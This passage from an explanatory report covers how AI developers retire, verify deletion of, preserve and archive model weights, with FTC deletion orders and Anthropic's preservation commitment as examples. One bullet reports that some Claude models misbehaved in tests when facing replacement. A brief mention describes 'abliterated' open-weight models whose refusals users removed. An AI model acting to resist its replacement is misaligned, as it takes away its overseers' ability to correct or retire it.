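| Servers' host memory and HBM | 1,000 | No | Stop the serving programs and clear the memory |
| Servers' disks | 500 | No | Purge each drive |
| Compiled engines for three types of GPU | 3 | No | Find them and purge the drives |
| 4-bit version on a researcher's laptop | 1 | No | Find it and purge the drive |
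| Decrypted copy at a partner company | 1 | No | Rely on the partner |

Destroying the master key makes eight of the 1,514 copies unreadable. Clearing the servers' memory removes another 1,000, which leaves 506. If the servers had stored only encrypted files, with no unwrapped keys on their disks, destroying the master key would also have made the 500 copies on those disks unreadable, leaving six. How much work retirement takes therefore depends on where the service was first set up to decrypt the weights.

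Purging the servers' disks is awkward because they probably hold other models by now. Erasing part of a drive usually relies on ordinary write commands, which can miss cells that still hold old data. Some drives can encrypt different areas with different keys, so an operator can erase one area and leave the rest. Otherwise, the operator has to move the other models elsewhere, purge the whole drive and copy those models back.

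The table leaves out a fragment of M1 (half the model) in a crash dump and a smaller model that the developer distilled from M1. Neither depends on the master key, so the developer has to find the dump and decide separately whether to delete the distilled model.

### What an outsider can check

A regulator, a customer or another developer may want proof that a company has deleted a model. The company can offer several kinds of evidence.

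| Evidence | What it supports | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion log | Someone ran a delete command on a named file | Old versions, backups and changes to the log |
| Sanitization certificate | A named person sanitized a particular drive | Copies on other drives |
| Record from an HSM | The device destroyed a key | Backups of the key and decrypted weights |
| Attestation | A machine is running approved software that erases the weights | Copies on other machines |

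Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend that a sanitization certificate record the device's serial number, the method and tool, how staff checked the result, and who signed it off. They say the main weakness is that a company's certificates will look complete even if some drives went missing before reaching the people who sanitize them.

An outsider can also test a device directly by filling its memory with random data and asking for all of it back. If the device returns everything and has no other storage, it has no room left for the weights. The owner could still have copied the weights to another machine beforehand.

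None of this evidence can prove that no other copy exists. Copying a file doesn't change the original, so examining or destroying one copy can't show whether someone duplicated it earlier. The best available evidence comes from an inventory and tamper-resistant logs of every read, both started long before the deletion. An auditor can then match each recorded copy to a destroyed key or a certificate and ask about any copy without a match. Signed statements by senior staff add some assurance, since lying to a regulator can bring penalties.

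### Orders to delete models

Regulators have already ordered companies to delete models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Everalbum of misleading users of its photo storage app, Ever. According to the FTC's complaint, Everalbum turned on face recognition automatically for most users, who couldn't switch it off, and kept photos it had promised to delete when users closed their accounts.

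The FTC approved its final order against Everalbum on 6 May 2021 (Singer and Goodyear, *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data*). The order required Everalbum to delete the photos and any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" with users' biometric data. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) thought this was probably the first FTC settlement to require the deletion of technology built with improperly obtained data, as well as the data itself.

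JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, reported that FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum order an "important course correction". He contrasted it with earlier settlements in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, but neither had to give up its algorithms. Deletion is a heavier penalty than a fine when the company's model is worth more than the fine.

The FTC later imposed similar terms on other companies, including WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) in 2022 and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023.

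The words "in whole or in part" would clearly cover a compressed or fine-tuned version of an affected model, and probably a distilled one too, because its training depended on the affected model. A company can't comply without knowing which models came from which data, so it needs the parent field in its inventory. If the same wording applied to a large language model, the developer could lose the whole model because of one improperly obtained dataset among thousands.

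Outsiders have limited ways to check compliance. According to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*, Everalbum had to submit a compliance report after a year, and the FTC said it would publish the report. Former employees and customers can challenge false claims in a public report, but the company writes the report, and it can't show that no engineer kept a copy.

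### Reasons to keep a model

Deleting every copy of a model can also do harm. A developer may need to return to an older model if its replacement turns out to be faulty. After an accident or an attack, investigators may need the exact version that was running, because a later one could behave differently. Researchers studying how models change over time need the old ones for comparison.

The law can require preservation too. A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to keep relevant evidence, which could include a model's weights. This obligation is known as a legal hold. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise staff to consult the people responsible for privacy and records before sanitizing anything. If one authority orders deletion while a court case requires preservation, the company has to ask the authority and the court to resolve the conflict. Until they do, it can encrypt the model and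 give the key to someone who can't use it alone.

Anthropic has gone further than the law requires. In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), published in November, the company promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as it exists. The promise also covers future models that it uses heavily inside the company. It gave four reasons:

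- Some Claude models misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other way to prevent it. Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less concerning if their weights survive.
- Some users value particular models even when newer ones are more capable.
- Researchers still have much to learn from past models.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls its most speculative reason.

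Anthropic describes preservation as a small, low-cost step, and the storage costs support this. At the $20 per terabyte per month assumed earlier, storing three copies of a 2 TB model costs $1,440 a year. Running a single replica continuously on ten accelerators, at an assumed $2 per accelerator per hour, costs about $175,000 a year.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, repeated the criticism that the promise would end with the company, and suggested arranging for someone else to take over the weights. Anthropic later said in its constitution for Claude, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave, that it will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist. It also added an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete the weights, so an order like the one against Everalbum would override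 the promise.

Some retired models remain in use. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company still offers the model to paying users and gives other access on request. It hasn't promised to do this for every model. A model in service is harder to protect than an archived one, which can stay encrypted and offline.

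Preserving a model creates a security risk because the developer has to protect the weights for decades. A copy with a constant 0.1% yearly chance of theft has about a 3% chance of being stolen within 30 years. Old models lose commercial value as better ones appear, but a dangerous ability may stay dangerous. But Anthropic's commitment doesn't require keeping every checkpoint, compressed version or server cache. A developer could honour a similar commitment by keeping two or three archived copies and deleting thousands of others.

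### Keeping an archive offline

An offline archive has no network connection, so an intruder on the developer's systems can't read or delete it. The developer encrypts the weights, writes them to drives or tapes, and stores these in locked facilities at two or more sites. It keeps the keys somewhere else, split among several holders.

The weights alone may not be enough to run the model in 20 years. The archive also needs:

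- a description of the architecture;
- the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens;
- a simple version of the software that runs the model, since today's accelerators and drivers may no longer exist;
- digests of every file;
- a set of questions with the model's original answers.

Storage media also age. Flash can lose data after years without power, and disks can fail mechanically. Staff therefore have to copy the archive to new media from time to time and sanitize the old media.

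To test a copy, staff can read every file once a year and compare its digest with the stored one, which takes about 2.2 hours for 2 TB at 250 MB per second. This check works on the encrypted files, so it doesn't expose the weights. If a file is damaged, staff can replace it with a copy from another site.

Every few years, staff can do a full recovery on an isolated machine. The key holders combine their shares, the machine decrypts and runs the model, and staff compare its answers with the original ones. Small rounding differences are normal, but nonsensical answers would mean something is missing. The test shows the keys still work, which digests can't. It also creates a decrypted copy, so staff have to purge the machine afterwards.

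### Published weights can't be recalled

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer delete every copy. Removing the files from its own page only stops new downloads from that page. If 100,000 people had downloaded the model and 99.9% of them agreed to delete it, 100 copies would remain, and anyone holding one could share it with everyone else. The developer also can't make these copies unusable by destroying an encryption key, because people downloaded the weights unencrypted. The leaked LLaMA and Mistral models could not be recalled for the same reason.

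Users also modify the copies. Companies studying open-weight models have noted that the original developer can't control every copy or later modification, Help Net Security reported. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a term for models whose users have removed their tendency to refuse requests. Many of these may be variants of the same few models. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability after publishing a model, it can release a safer version, but users don't have to switch to it.

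Permanence also has benefits. Users of a published model don't depend on the developer's prices, policies or survival, and thousands of independent copies preserve the model better than any archive. CBS News reported that when Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 attack on its servers, safeguards on leading closed models blocked some of the work, so the company used open-weight models instead. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models.

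A developer that is unsure about a model can offer it as a service first and publish the weights later, but once it has published the weights, it can't go back to offering the model only as a service.
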